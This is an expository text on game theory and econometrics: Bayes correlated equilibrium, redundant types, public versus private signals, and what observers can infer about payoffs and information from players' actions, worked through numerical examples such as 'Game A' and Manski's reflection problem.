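Learning ε₂ changes player 1's belief about player 2's belief, but not player 1's own belief about the state. Game theorists describe a player's information with a belief hierarchy, which contains the player's beliefs about the state, their beliefs about the others' beliefs about the state, and so on without end. A signal that leaves the whole hierarchy unchanged can still affect play, and not only by helping players choose among equilibria. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) gives a simple example.

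Player 2 chooses L or R. L is correct in one state and R in the other, and both players think the states are equally likely. Player 1 can take a sure payoff of 0.6 or bet that player 2 will choose correctly. The bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Player 2 earns nothing in any case, so is willing to choose either action.

If neither player has a signal, player 2's choice cannot depend on the state. The bet wins half the time, so player 1 takes the 0.6.

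Now suppose each player privately receives a label, red or blue. In both states, each player is equally likely to get either label. The labels match with probability 2/3 in the state where L is correct, and with probability 1/3 in the state where R is correct. A player's own label gives no information about the state. It gives no information about the other player's beliefs either, since the other player also thinks the states are equally likely whatever their label. So the players' belief hierarchies are the same as if there were no labels.

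But suppose that player 2 chooses L when red and R when blue. For a red player 1, the bet wins if L is correct and the labels match, or if R is correct and they differ. Each case has probability 1/3, so the bet wins with probability 2/3 and is better than the sure payoff of 0.6. A blue player 1 would win the bet with probability only 1/3, and so takes the sure payoff. The two versions of player 1 have identical beliefs about the state at every order, but they act differently.

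A player's type is the player's information and the beliefs that go with it. Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, calls a model redundant if two types of the same player have the same belief hierarchy. The name is a little misleading, since such types can matter by letting players' actions correlate with the state. In the example, the two labels are informative only when combined.

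Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability*, point out that the usual hierarchy omits how a player's beliefs would change on learning the other player's type. A red player 1 thinks that L is correct with probability 1/2, but would raise this to 2/3 on learning that player 2 was red and lower it to 1/3 on learning that player 2 was blue. Without labels, player 1 would have nothing like this to learn about player 2. Ely and Pęski build a richer hierarchy from these conditional beliefs. An action is rationalizable if a player could justify it by a belief about the other player that assumes the other's actions are justifiable too. Two types have the same rationalizable actions in every two-player game if and only if their richer hierarchies are the same.

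Dekel and colleagues keep the usual belief hierarchy but allow a wider range of justifications for an action. Player 1 may suspect that player 2's choice is correlated with the state, even if nothing in the model explains the correlation. Player 1 could then justify betting with or without the labels. More generally, any two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions. The prediction is weaker than under the narrower definition, which rules out the bet when there are no labels.

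*Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information* (Liu, 2015) takes a third approach. It shows that any model with redundant types splits in exactly one way into a model without redundant types and a correlating device that is uninformative to each player individually. In the betting example, these are the game without labels and the pair of labels.

A device of this kind can have a large effect. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, use an example of Liu's with two equally likely states and two actions, α and β. Both players earn 1 if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and otherwise they earn nothing. Without signals, each expects 1/2 whatever they do. Suppose a mediator who knows the state recommends (α, α) or (β, β) with equal probability in the first state, and (α, β) or (β, α) with equal probability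 in the second. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own recommendation, but both earn 1 every time if they follow the recommendations.

Morris and Ui show that much the same thing can happen without a mediator. They add a rare third state, in which player 1 should choose α whatever player 2 does, and player 2 should choose the opposite of player 1. The state depends on a random number n. It is the rare state if n is 0, the state where the players should match if n is odd, and the state where they should differ if n is any other even number. Player 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on contains n, and player 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and so on contains it. In each pair, the lower number is slightly more likely.

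Player 1 chooses α when n is 0. When player 2 knows only that n is 0 or 1, the rare state is slightly more likely, so player 2 chooses β. When player 1 knows only that n is 1 or 2, 1 is slightly more likely, so player 1 chooses β to match player 2. The same reasoning determines every other action, so there is only one equilibrium, in which both players always earn 1. As the rare state becomes less likely, the players' beliefs about the state approach those in the game without signals, but their behaviour does not approach any equilibrium of that game. An analyst with a nearly correct account of the players' beliefs about payoffs could still make a badly wrong prediction.

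None of this affects Game A, where actions depend only on the players' expectations of the state and of one another's expectations. A signal that changes none of these expectations doesn't change the actions. Linear-quadratic games like Game A are convenient partly because their players ignore such signals, whether public or private.

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

An observer who does not know the players' signals wants a list of every outcome that could occur under any of them. Bergemann and Morris found a way to get this list without solving the game separately for every information structure. They assume that Aumann's mediator also knows the state.

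Let ψ(a, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and the players choose the actions a = (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where aᵢ is player i's action and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. Let p(θ) be the prior probability of θ, and uᵢ player i's payoff. The distribution ψ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The first is obedience. For every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

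Σ ψ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

where the sum is over the state and the other players' actions. This means that a player who knows only their own recommendation cannot expect to gain by doing something else. The second condition is consistency with the prior. For every state θ, the sum of ψ(a, θ) over all actions must equal p(θ), because a mediator can inform players about the state but cannot change how likely it is.

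If the players already have signals, obedience must hold for every combination of signal and recommendation. With only one possible state, the definition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

In the entry game, suppose the mediator recommends that exactly one firm, chosen at random, enter when demand is high, and that neither enter when demand is low. A firm told to enter knows it will earn 4. A firm told to stay out thinks there is a 1/3 probability that demand is high and its rival is entering, and a 2/3 probability that demand is low and its rival is staying out. Its expected payoff from entering is therefore 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, so it obeys. Each firm earns 1 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had seen the survey. An observer who assumed that both firms knew demand would again underestimate what a second entrant could earn.

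Bergemann and Morris proved that a distribution of actions and states is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if it can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the players receive some additional signals.

- Start with a Bayes Nash equilibrium under any signals. A player may choose the same action after several different signals, and it must be a best response after each of them. It is therefore still a best response if the player knows only that one of those signals has occurred, which is what a recommendation of that action would convey. This establishes obedience. Consistency holds because the signals do not affect the distribution of the state.
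- Start with a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Let each player's additional signal be the mediator's recommendation. Obedience means that following it is a best response when the others follow theirs, so the players are in a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

Game A illustrates the first part. A player who forgot both signals and remembered only their action, a, would estimate the state as 15a/14 and the average action as 13a/14. Their best response is half the sum of these two estimates, which is again a.

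Bergemann and Morris's definition assumes a mediator who knows more about the state than all the players together. They concede that this assumption would look contrived if their aim were only to define a new kind of equilibrium, and that their definition is weaker than any earlier version of correlated equilibrium for games of incomplete information. They justify the assumption by the theorem, since it makes the definition cover every information structure.

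Both conditions are linear in ψ, so linear programming can check them. Linearity also means that any mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2018) uses this property to allow bidders' information to differ from one auction to the next.

A mediator has less influence over players who already know more. Bergemann and Morris consider a firm that gains 0.55 from investing in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, with both equally likely. If the firm has no information, a mediator can persuade it to invest in every good state and up to 55% of bad ones. If the firm already knows the state, the mediator cannot influence it. But a signal that is right only 60% of the time doesn't change what the mediator can achieve, because it is too weak to change the firm's decision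 on its own.

The theorem covers each outcome that some signals could produce, but replacing those signals with recommendations may introduce other equilibria. In an example from Whitmeyer, two players each have a target action. One player, selected at random, always does best by choosing their own target. The other does best by choosing their own target if the first player chooses theirs, and by avoiding it otherwise. A recommendation reveals a player's target but not who has which role. There is then an equilibrium in which both players choose their targets and another in which both avoid them. If a public signal also reveals the roles, the only equilibrium is for both to choose their targets.

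Whitmeyer proves that recommendations are always enough in games of incomplete information only for a designer who assumes that players will choose the designer's favourite equilibrium. This makes the theorem less useful for prediction. An observer can learn from a list of Bayes correlated equilibria which outcomes could each happen under some signals, but not which outcomes are possible under the same signals.

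### Separating the public part from the private part

Most information structures mix public and private information. A structure is purely private if no informative part of the players' signals is common knowledge among them. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) shows that any other structure produces the same beliefs as a public draw that selects one of several purely private structures.

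In Game A, the public signal y is this draw. After seeing it, all players believe that the state has mean y/2 and precision 2, and they then receive private signals as if this had been the prior.

The public part does not require an announcement. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, each of two players privately receives one of three signals, but player 1's first signal and player 2's third always occur together. Both players therefore know whether this pair has occurred, and each knows that the other knows. This makes the pair's occurrence public information, even though each player sees only their own signal.

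With this decomposition, someone who wants to influence play can first find the best purely private structure for each belief the players might share, and then find the best public draw among those structures.

The entry game shows why it matters that signals are private. Suppose a trade association wants to maximise the firms' total profit but can use only public signals. If it reveals that demand is high, both firms enter and share the market. To deter the second firm, it has to make the good news less reliable, for example by also announcing good news in one fifth of low-demand markets. After such an announcement, demand is high with probability 5/6, and a second entrant would just break even. One firm enters, a sunspot can determine which, and the firms' total profit averages 1.8, the most that public signals can achieve. With the private recommendations described earlier, the total is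 2, because the association can give the entrant accurate news without giving the rival the same news.

Bergemann and Morris find a similar contrast when a government wants two firms to invest as often as possible and each firm's investment slightly affects the other's profit. If the investments are complements, the government should use a public signal, because a firm is easier to persuade when it knows the other will invest too. If they are substitutes, it should use private signals and avoid having both firms invest in the bad state.

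### Would players pay for useless signals?

Getting information usually takes money or attention. If this keeps players from acquiring signals unrelated to payoffs, an observer could rule out many of these outcomes. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) examines games in which players choose what information to acquire, at a cost. Denti and Ravid assume that players can learn anything about the state and about each other's information, that learning nothing is free, and that more informative signals always cost more.

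Under these assumptions, outcomes must satisfy both obedience and a condition that Denti and Ravid call separation. Separation requires that if two recommendations lead a player to different beliefs about the state or the others' actions, no action is a best response to both. If some action were, the player could save money by taking it in both cases without distinguishing between the recommendations.

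Aumann's recommendations pass this test. A player told to play C strictly prefers C, and a player told to play B strictly prefers B, so seeing the recommendation is valuable even though it isn't about the payoffs. The labels player 2 sees in the betting example fail the test. Red and blue lead to different beliefs about player 1 and the state, but player 2 is indifferent between L and R under either label, so seeing the label has no value to player 2.

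Denti and Ravid show that such failures are exceptional. For almost all payoffs, obedient outcomes that satisfy separation come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated equilibrium, so the objection rules out very little. An observer could use separation to exclude an outcome only if they were confident that the payoffs had some special feature, such as player 2's exact indifference.

The cost of information matters much more for welfare. For any outcome that satisfies separation, a player's payoff after paying for information can lie anywhere between two bounds. The upper bound is the payoff from following the recommendations without paying for them. The lower bound is the most the player could earn by always taking the same action while the others follow their recommendations.

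In Aumann's example, the upper bound is 5. The other player chooses C two thirds of the time, so a player who ignored the recommendations would earn 14/3 from either action. Each player also earns 14/3 in the symmetric equilibrium without signals. The cost of information could therefore cancel the entire gain from private recommendations, and an observer who saw only the actions could not tell whether it had.

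Whether players get information for free or at a cost can affect policy. Denti and Ravid consider investors who may attack a distressed financial institution, and a planner who judges policies by the lowest welfare they could produce. If the investors' information is free, the planner may want to strengthen the institution. If the investors have to acquire it at a cost, strengthening the institution does not improve the worst case, and the planner never does so.

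## What do actions reveal when the players' signals are unknown?

When the payoffs are known, the theorem on Bayes correlated equilibrium describes every outcome that some signals could produce. Bergemann and Morris also study the reverse problem in the linear-quadratic game, where a player's best action is rE[A] + sE[θ] + k and the observer wants to learn r, s and k from the players' actions.

The observer sees what each player did and what the state turned out to be in each of many plays of the same game, but doesn't see the players' signals. A researcher who compares stock analysts' recommendations with the later performance of the shares has roughly this kind of data.

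### When the observer knows how precise the signals are

Suppose the data come from Game A, where r = 0.5, s = 0.5, k = 0 and every precision is 1. The observer can calculate three numbers. Actions rise by 0.6 on average when the state rises by 1. Given the state, the average action has a variance of 0.16, which comes from the public error. Individual actions have a variance of 0.04 around the average action, which comes from the private errors.

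If the observer knows that both signals have a precision of 1, the private signal must have a weight of 0.2, because 0.2² is 0.04, and the public signal a weight of 0.4, because 0.4² is 0.16. In equilibrium, the ratio of the public weight to the private weight is τy/(τx(1 − r)). Here the ratio is 2 and the precisions are equal, so r = 0.5. The formula for the private weight then gives s = 0.5, and the mean action gives k = 0.

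The errors in the signals help this observer. If the players knew the state, they would all choose (sθ + k)/(1 − r), so the observer could learn only the ratios s/(1 − r) and k/(1 − r). A game with r = 0.5 and s = 0.5 would look the same as one with r = 0 and s = 1. Bergemann and Morris accordingly find that r is point identified only if both signals contain some noise and some information.

An observer who assumes the wrong precisions may get the wrong answer with no sign of the error. For example, an observer who assumes a private precision of 0.36 and a public precision of 1.44 will calculate weights of 0.12 and 0.48. The public signal then seems to be four times as precise as the private one and to get four times the weight, so the observer concludes that r is zero and that players ignore one another. The observer can detect some other mistakes. Precisions of 1 and 4 would imply weights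 of 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1, but actions respond to the state by only 0.6.

### Two equations and three unknowns

An observer who knows nothing about the signals can still use the fact that players respond optimally to whatever they know. This gives two equations.

The first is the earlier formula for the mean action, μa, which holds because players' expectations are right on average:

μa = (k + sμ)/(1 − r)

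For the second, multiply both sides of the best response by a − μa and take the average. Players know their own actions, so any error in their estimate of θ must be uncorrelated with a. Otherwise they could have used a to improve the estimate. The same is true of their estimate of A. The expectations therefore drop out, leaving

Var(a) = r·Cov(a, A) + s·Cov(a, θ)

Bergemann and Morris show that normally distributed data cannot narrow down r, s and k any further than the two equations do. Any values that satisfy both equations can explain the data if the players have suitable signals, and one private and one public signal are always enough.

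The sign of s follows from the second equation. In a large population of similar players, Cov(a, A) equals the variance of the average action, which cannot exceed Var(a), the variance of individual actions. Since r is less than 1, r·Cov(a, A) is smaller than Var(a), so s·Cov(a, θ) is positive. Therefore s is positive if actions rise with the state and negative if they fall with it.

The equations do not reveal the sign of r. With Game A's moments, the second equation is 0.56 = 0.52r + 0.6s, so

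s = (14 − 13r)/15

and any r below 1 will do. The first equation gives k = 0 in every case, because the mean action and the mean state are both zero.

### Complements and substitutes with identical data

The precisions that go with each r follow from the same three numbers as before. The private errors contribute αx²/τx = 0.04 to the variance of actions and the public error contributes αy²/τy = 0.16, so

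αx = 0.2√τx and αy = 0.4√τy

The weights must add up to 0.6, which means that √τx + 2√τy = 3. The equilibrium ratio of the weights gives a second condition, √τy = 2(1 − r)√τx. Solving the two together,

τx = 9/(5 − 4r)² and τy = 36(1 − r)²/(5 − 4r)²

The table shows three of the games that fit.

| r | s | τx | τy | Weight on private signal | Weight on public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Game A) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
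| 0 | 14/15 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 3/25 | 12/25 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1/9 | 16/9 | 1/15 | 8/15 |

For the last row, the weights add up to 9/15, or 0.6. The private errors have a variance of 9, so they contribute (1/15)² × 9 = 0.04 to the variance of actions. The public error has a variance of 9/16 and contributes (8/15)² × 9/16 = 0.16. All three numbers are the same as in Game A. Because everything is normally distributed, the whole joint distribution of actions and states is also the same, so more data would not help distinguish the two games.

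The players in the first row might be investors who gain when others invest, and those in the last row might be producers who lose when others expand. The investors put extra weight on the public signal because they want to match one another. The producers would rather act differently from one another, but they still follow the public signal because it is much more precise than their private signals.

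Game A is one example of a general result. Bergemann and Morris find that for any pattern of correlations the model allows and any r below 1, exactly one pair of precisions produces that pattern. The model is therefore very hard to refute. One pattern that would refute it is variation in actions that is uncorrelated with the state, because players in this game ignore signals that carry no information about the state.

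The ambiguity about r matters when payoffs change. A subsidy that raises k by 0.1 raises the mean action by 0.1/(1 − r), whatever the players know. The increase is 0.2 in the first game, 0.1 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Complements amplify the subsidy's effect and substitutes dampen it, so an observer who does not know r cannot tell which to expect.

Other predictions are less sensitive. If the government revealed the state to everyone, actions would respond to it by s/(1 − r), which Bergemann and Morris call the equilibrium slope. For data like Game A's,

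s/(1 − r) = 13/15 + 1/(15(1 − r))

This is 1 in the first game, 0.93 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Because it is above 13/15, or about 0.87, for every r below 1, the observer can be sure that the response would rise from 0.6 to more than 13/15. The observer cannot set an upper limit, because the slope grows without bound as r approaches 1.

### High stakes or good information?

Bergemann and Morris trace the difficulty to what they call an attribution problem. Actions may follow the state closely because the state matters a great deal to the players or because they are well informed about it.

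An observer who looks only at the covariance between action and state faces this problem even when one person acts alone. If the state has a variance of 1, someone with s = 1.2 and a signal of precision 1 estimates the state as half the signal, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Someone with s = 0.8 and a signal of precision 3 estimates it as three quarters of the signal, so the covariance is also 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

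The variance of the action distinguishes these two people. It is 0.72 for the first, who reacts strongly to a noisy signal, and 0.48 for the second. With r = 0, the second moment equation becomes s = Var(a)/Cov(a, θ), which gives the correct values of 1.2 and 0.8. Bergemann and Morris's own equation therefore identifies s for a single decision-maker unless the observer ignores the variance, although they describe s as only partially identified even with one decision-maker.

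The variance of players' actions depends both on how strongly they react to the state (s) and on how strongly they react to one another (r). It gives only one equation, which is not enough to separate s from r. In Game A, the state matters only moderately, but each player also responds to the others' responses. In the game with r = −1, the state matters more than three times as much, but players hold back because they expect the others to respond too.

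### Knowing a little about the signals

An observer who does not know the exact precision of the players' signals may still know that the players have at least a certain amount of information. For example, all firms in an industry may read an official forecast with a published record of errors. That record gives a minimum for the precision of their public information, because the firms may have better information as well. Similarly, each firm's own sales figures could provide a minimum for the precision of its private information.

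Bergemann and Morris first work out how such minimums narrow the range of possible outcomes when the payoffs are known. The range narrows because players who receive extra signals still have at least the information that the minimums guarantee. With the payoffs of Game A and no minimums, the correlation between two players' actions can be anything from 0 to 1. If both precisions are at least 1, that correlation must be at least about 0.91, and the squared correlation between an action and the state must be at least 0.64.

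When the payoffs are unknown, the same minimums restrict r, and the two kinds of signal do so in opposite directions. Among the games that fit Game A's data, those with a higher r have more precise private signals and less precise public ones. A minimum for private precision therefore rules out low values of r, and a minimum for public precision rules out high ones:

- If τx is at least 0.36, r is at least 0.
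- If τy is at least 1.44, r is at most 0.

The reason is that the public error contributes four times as much to the variance of the players' actions as the private errors do. If the observer learns that the private signals are accurate, players who cared only about the state would rely on them heavily, and the public error would have little influence. Because its influence is large, the players must be giving the public signal more weight than its accuracy warrants, which they do only if they want to match one another's actions. If the observer learns instead that the public signal is very accurate, the players' actions differ more than they would if players cared only about the state. The players must then be giving extra weight to their private signals, which means that they want their actions to differ from one another's.

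The next table shows how the range of possible values narrows as the observer learns more. The same minimum applies to both precisions in each row.

| Known minimum for τx and τy | Possible values of r | Possible values of s/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1 | Above 0.87 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.88 | 0.92 to 1.40 |
| 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.96 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Once both minimums equal the true precisions, only Game A is left, because a higher r would require a public signal with precision below 1 and a lower r would require private signals with precision below 1.

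Bergemann and Morris prove that the bounds on s/(1 − r) tighten as the minimums rise, as they do in the table. They also state, in Proposition 13, that both bounds converge to a common limit as the minimums increase indefinitely. The printed limit for Game A is 0.6, which cannot be right, since every possible slope is above 0.87. In the proof, the data stay fixed while the minimums rise indefinitely, but no r below 1 fits these data if τx is at least 9 or τy is at least 2.25. The bounds meet at the true slope, 1, when the minimums reach the true precisions.

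Their Proposition 14 concerns the sign of r, but its inequalities appear to be reversed. As printed, it implies that knowing that precision exceeds a sufficiently low minimum reveals the sign. The proof uses the standard deviation of the noise, which is small when precision is high, so the proposition should require a sufficiently high minimum. In Game A, the true value of τx is 1, so an observer could know that it is above 0.36. Under the corrected proposition, that observer could conclude that actions are complements.

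A correct minimum for public precision could never have shown this, because it places only an upper limit on r and so can reveal substitutes but not complements. This is a drawback for observers outside the industry, who can read official forecasts more easily than firms' private records.

A minimum that is too high can mislead an observer. In Game A, an observer who wrongly believes that τx is at least 4 will conclude that r is at least 0.875, and nothing in the data will contradict this. If the observer also knows that τy is at least 1, which implies that r is at most 0.5, the two bounds on r conflict and the observer can detect the mistake.

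An observer does much better with a record of the forecast itself, and not just of its accuracy. All the players know the forecast, y, so any error in their estimates must be uncorrelated with it. Multiplying the best response by y minus its mean and taking averages gives

Cov(a, y) = r·Cov(A, y) + s·Cov(θ, y)

Since Cov(a, y) and Cov(A, y) are equal, s/(1 − r) = Cov(a, y)/Cov(θ, y). In Game A, both covariances in this ratio are 1, so the slope is 1, and the earlier formula for the slope gives r = 0.5. This works whatever else the players know, as long as they have all seen the forecast. A record of each player's private signal would also work, since it gives the equation 0.8 = 0.6r + s. The only solution to this equation and the second moment equation together is r = 0.5 and s = 0.5.

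Price data can help too. If the players are producers who sell at a price of sθ + rA + k, the price depends on actual demand θ and actual output A, not on what anyone expected. An observer who sees price, demand and output in a few markets can solve for r, s and k directly.

### The reflection problem

Sociologists and economists had faced a similar difficulty in studies of peer influence. Manski (2006) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that members of the same group often behave alike. One possible explanation is that they influence one another. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993), he asks whether data on behaviour can show that a group's average behaviour affects its members. He calls the difficulty of showing this the reflection problem, because the average itself reflects what the members do.

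In the linear version of the model, a pupil's expected achievement is β times the average achievement of a reference group plus γ times a characteristic z of the pupil. Averaging over the group gives a mean achievement of γ/(1 − β) times the mean of z. If everyone in the group has the same z, such as the quality of their teacher, the observer can learn only γ/(1 − β). A value of 2 could mean that teaching has an effect of 2 and pupils ignore one another, or that teaching has an effect of 1 and pupils' influence on one another doubles it. The same ambiguity arises in the linear-quadratic game when all players know the state, with r in place of β and s in place of γ.

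The observer can make progress if z differs within groups and its average differs between them. Suppose z is ability, and a pupil's achievement rises by 1 with an extra point of their own ability and also by 1 with an extra point of the group's average ability. Then γ = 1 and, if classmates' ability matters only through their achievement, β/(1 − β) = 1, so β = 0.5. Manski calls the direct influence of a group's characteristics an exogenous effect, and the influence of its behaviour an endogenous effect. A teenager may be more likely to drop out of school because classmates are dropping out, which is an endogenous effect, or because of the social background of the families at the school, which is an exogenous effect.

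The observer also has to know which groups influence the players. In a 1991 working paper with the same title, Manski considers a researcher who records pupils' ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that pupils compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability has no direct effect, the data will fit a model in which achievement mirrors the group's achievement. If the researcher instead assumes that the reference group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity both have direct effects, the same data will fit a model with no peer influence. Manski suggests that economists and sociologists have been able to disagree about peer influence for so long because data on behaviour cannot easily settle the matter.

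Bergemann and Morris present their result for known precisions as an extension of Manski's positive finding to players with incomplete information. That finding covers the case in which a group affects its members only through its average behaviour. The parallel is not exact, because Manski's observer needs people in the same group to differ in z, whereas the state in Game A is the same for everyone. In Game A, the observer can separate r from s because noise in the signals keeps the average action from being perfectly correlated with the state. An observer who does not know how much noise there is cannot use it in this way, and so cannot determine even the sign of r.

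In *Linear Social Interactions Models*, Blume, Brock and colleagues (2013) also analyze peer influence using a game of incomplete information with linear equilibrium strategies. Like Manski, they want to recover the strength of social influence, and they specify what people know about one another. Bergemann and Morris's result is a reason to examine that specification carefully, since in their game a different assumption about the signals can change an observer's conclusion from complements to substitutes.

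### How much depends on the assumptions?

The two moment equations do not depend on normality, because their derivation uses only the linear best response and the fact that players do not make avoidable errors. Miyashita makes the same point for a more general game, where the equations hold under any distribution of the state and signals as long as payoffs are quadratic. The inference about the sign of s therefore holds without normality. The ambiguity about r could shrink if the data are not normally distributed, because such data contain information beyond means, variances and covariances. Some of the games on the line s = (14 − 13r)/15 might match those moments but fail to reproduce other features of the data. The formulas for the precisions and the bounds on r do rely on normality.

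Bergemann and Morris's assumption that every player has the same r and s matters more. Miyashita lets them differ, so each player has their own moment equation, with a separate interaction parameter for every other player. As the number of players grows, the number of unknowns then grows much faster than the number of equations, and the observer may be unable to determine even the sign of s. Suppose that player 2 always chooses 2θ, and player 1's best action is 0.9 times player 2's action minus 0.8θ. If both know the state, player 1 chooses 1.8θ − 0.8θ = θ. Player 1's action therefore rises with the state, although it would fall as the state rose if player 2's action stayed the same.

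The claim that players do not make avoidable errors depends on the common prior. People who overestimate the accuracy of their own information do make such errors. For example, someone acting alone with s = 1, who has a signal of precision 1 but believes its precision is 3, chooses 0.75x when 0.5x would be right. The variance of the action is 1.125 and its covariance with the state is 0.75, so an observer who trusts the moment equation will conclude that s = 1.5, mistaking overconfidence for higher stakes.

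In all the games that fit Game A's data, the players share a correct prior and play the only equilibrium. The games differ only in the players' payoffs and the quality of their signals, so the ambiguity about r arises even with a common prior. Dropping that prior would make the observer's task harder. Bergemann and Morris contrast their result with earlier work by Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer on entry games, in which the observer learns less because players need not be in equilibrium.

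Miyashita shows that the distribution of actions at just two levels of the state is enough for the observer if the prior is known and everything is normal and linear. The observer could recover Game A's moments from data on good years and bad years, provided there were enough markets in each to show how much the average action varies.

But the observer does need to see everything in the state that affects payoffs. If firms also have different costs that do not appear in the data, part of the 0.04 variance in individual actions may come from those costs rather than from errors in private signals. An observer who attributes all of it to errors will miscalculate the weight on the private signal, and therefore r.

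An observer who sees only actions can learn much less. Without Cov(a, θ), the second moment equation does not restrict r, and the observer cannot determine even the sign of s, because high actions could have gone with either high states or low ones. In the lecture slides *Information and Interaction*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2018) show that any pattern of variances and covariances in players' actions is consistent with three quite different explanations. They have in mind firms facing productivity shocks, and the question of why output might rise and fall together across an economy.

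Imagine two firms whose outputs each have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 1. The three explanations are:

- **Related shocks.** Each firm knows its own shock and simply produces that amount. The outputs move together because the shocks do.
- **Interaction.** The shocks, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent with a variance of 1, and both firms know both. Firm 1's best output is half of firm 2's plus 0.75θ₁, and the reverse is true for firm 2. In equilibrium firm 1 produces θ₁ + 0.5θ₂.
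- **Confusion.** The shocks are again independent with a variance of 1, but neither firm cares what the other does. Firm 1's best output is 1.25θ₁, but it sees only the sum θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. Its best estimate of θ₁ is 0.8 times this sum, so it produces θ₁ + 0.5θ₂.

Data on the shocks would rule out the first explanation if the shocks were independent. They would not distinguish between the other two, because each firm responds to the shocks in the same way under both explanations. Firm 1 responds to firm 2's shock either because firm 2's output affects firm 1's profits or because firm 1 cannot tell the two shocks apart.

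## Can the observer learn what the players knew?

The three games that fit Game A's data differ in both their payoffs and the precision of the players' signals, so an observer who sees only actions and states can recover neither. In a June 2026 version of the paper on information structures, Miyashita shows that the observer can recover a simplified description of the players' information without knowing their payoffs. From that description, the observer can work out the least that each player must have known about the state.

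### One signal for each player

Miyashita calls the simplified description a canonical information structure. Each player i sees a single number,

Sᵢ = hᵢθ + eᵢ

where hᵢ is the player's exposure to the state and eᵢ is noise that is unrelated to the state. The scale of a signal does not matter, so Miyashita sets its variance to 1. The noise may be correlated across players, which lets one signal do the work of two. The part of the noise that players have in common stands in for the error in a public signal.

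In Game A, a player's action is 0.6θ + 0.2εᵢ + 0.4ε, and its variance is 0.56. Dividing the action by its standard deviation, about 0.75, gives the canonical signal:

- The exposure is about 0.80. Its square, 9/14, is the share of the signal's variance that comes from the state.
- The variance of the noise is (0.04 + 0.16)/0.56, or 5/14.
- The covariance between two players' noise is 0.16/0.56, or 2/7, because they share only the public error.

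Miyashita also works through an example with one public and one private signal. For the canonical signal to have a variance of 1, the variance of its noise must be the sum of the two squared noise terms divided by the variance of the action, as in the second line above. The formula in the paper differs, apparently because of a misprint.

The players in Game A would choose the same actions if they saw only their canonical signals. Each player's canonical signal is their action on a different scale and, as with Bayes correlated equilibrium, a player who knows only their own equilibrium action has no reason to change it. The same construction therefore works in any linear-quadratic game with normally distributed signals.

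Even an observer who knew r, s and k exactly and had unlimited data on actions and states therefore could not tell whether the players in Game A had a public and a private signal or one correlated signal each. With correlated signals, nothing is public, since each player sees a different number and none knows what the others have seen. An observer who knows the payoffs can calculate that both precisions are 1, but only by assuming that each player has one public and one private signal.

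### Recovering the signal from data

To find the canonical signals, the observer regresses each player's action on the state. In Game A, the slope is 0.6, and the residuals have a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.16 between players. Dividing the slope by the standard deviation of the action gives the exposure. Dividing the residual variance and covariance by the variance of the action, 0.56, gives 5/14 and 2/7. The calculation does not use the payoffs, so the three games that fit Game A's data all have the same canonical signals.

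The observer can allow for players who differ in both their payoffs and their information, given enough data on each player or type of player. Miyashita suggests that a type might be a group of firms in one region or industry.

If two firms' outputs tend to move in opposite directions, the observer can't tell from the regression whether their signals are negatively correlated or the firms react in opposite ways to similar signals. Miyashita resolves this by defining every signal so that it rises with the state, which is harmless because a signal and its negative contain the same information. This convention doesn't help if a firm's output is unrelated to the state. In that case, the observer learns the size of the correlation between that firm's noise and another firm's, but not its sign.

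### The least that players must have known

Players know at least as much as their canonical signals convey. They choose their actions using their actual signals, so those signals must be at least as informative about the state as the actions are.

Miyashita measures information by the fraction of the state's variance that a player's signals remove. That fraction is at least the squared correlation between the player's action and the state, which is 9/14, or 0.643, in Game A. The table compares this bound with what players actually know in each of the three games.

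| r | s | Fraction of the state's variance that a player's signals remove | Lower bound from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Game A) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.643 |
| 0 | 14/15 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 0.654 | 0.643 |

The bound is exact when r = 0 because players then care only about the state. Each player's action is s times their best estimate of the state, so an observer who sees the action learns as much about the state as the player knew. In Game A, a player's best estimate gives equal weight to the two signals, but their action gives twice as much weight to the public one, so the action is a less accurate guide to the state than the estimate. When r = −1, players' actions don't reveal their estimates because they give too little weight to the public signal.

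The gap is small in these games, but it can be larger. If r were close to 1, the same data would require a private precision of nearly 9 and hardly any public information. Players could then remove almost 90% of the state's variance, but their actions would not show how much they knew, because they would care so much about matching one another.

The gap is also larger for groups. In Game A, if all the players pooled their signals, their private errors would cancel out and they could work out the state exactly. An observer learns much less from their actions, because the public error remains however many actions the observer averages. Seeing the average action removes only 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the state's variance.

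A similar lower bound applies to how well players can predict one another. In Game A, knowing one player's action removes 86% of the variance of another's, so the players' signals must remove at least that much. They actually remove 90%. The bound is not exact even in the game with r = 0, where the true figure is 92%.

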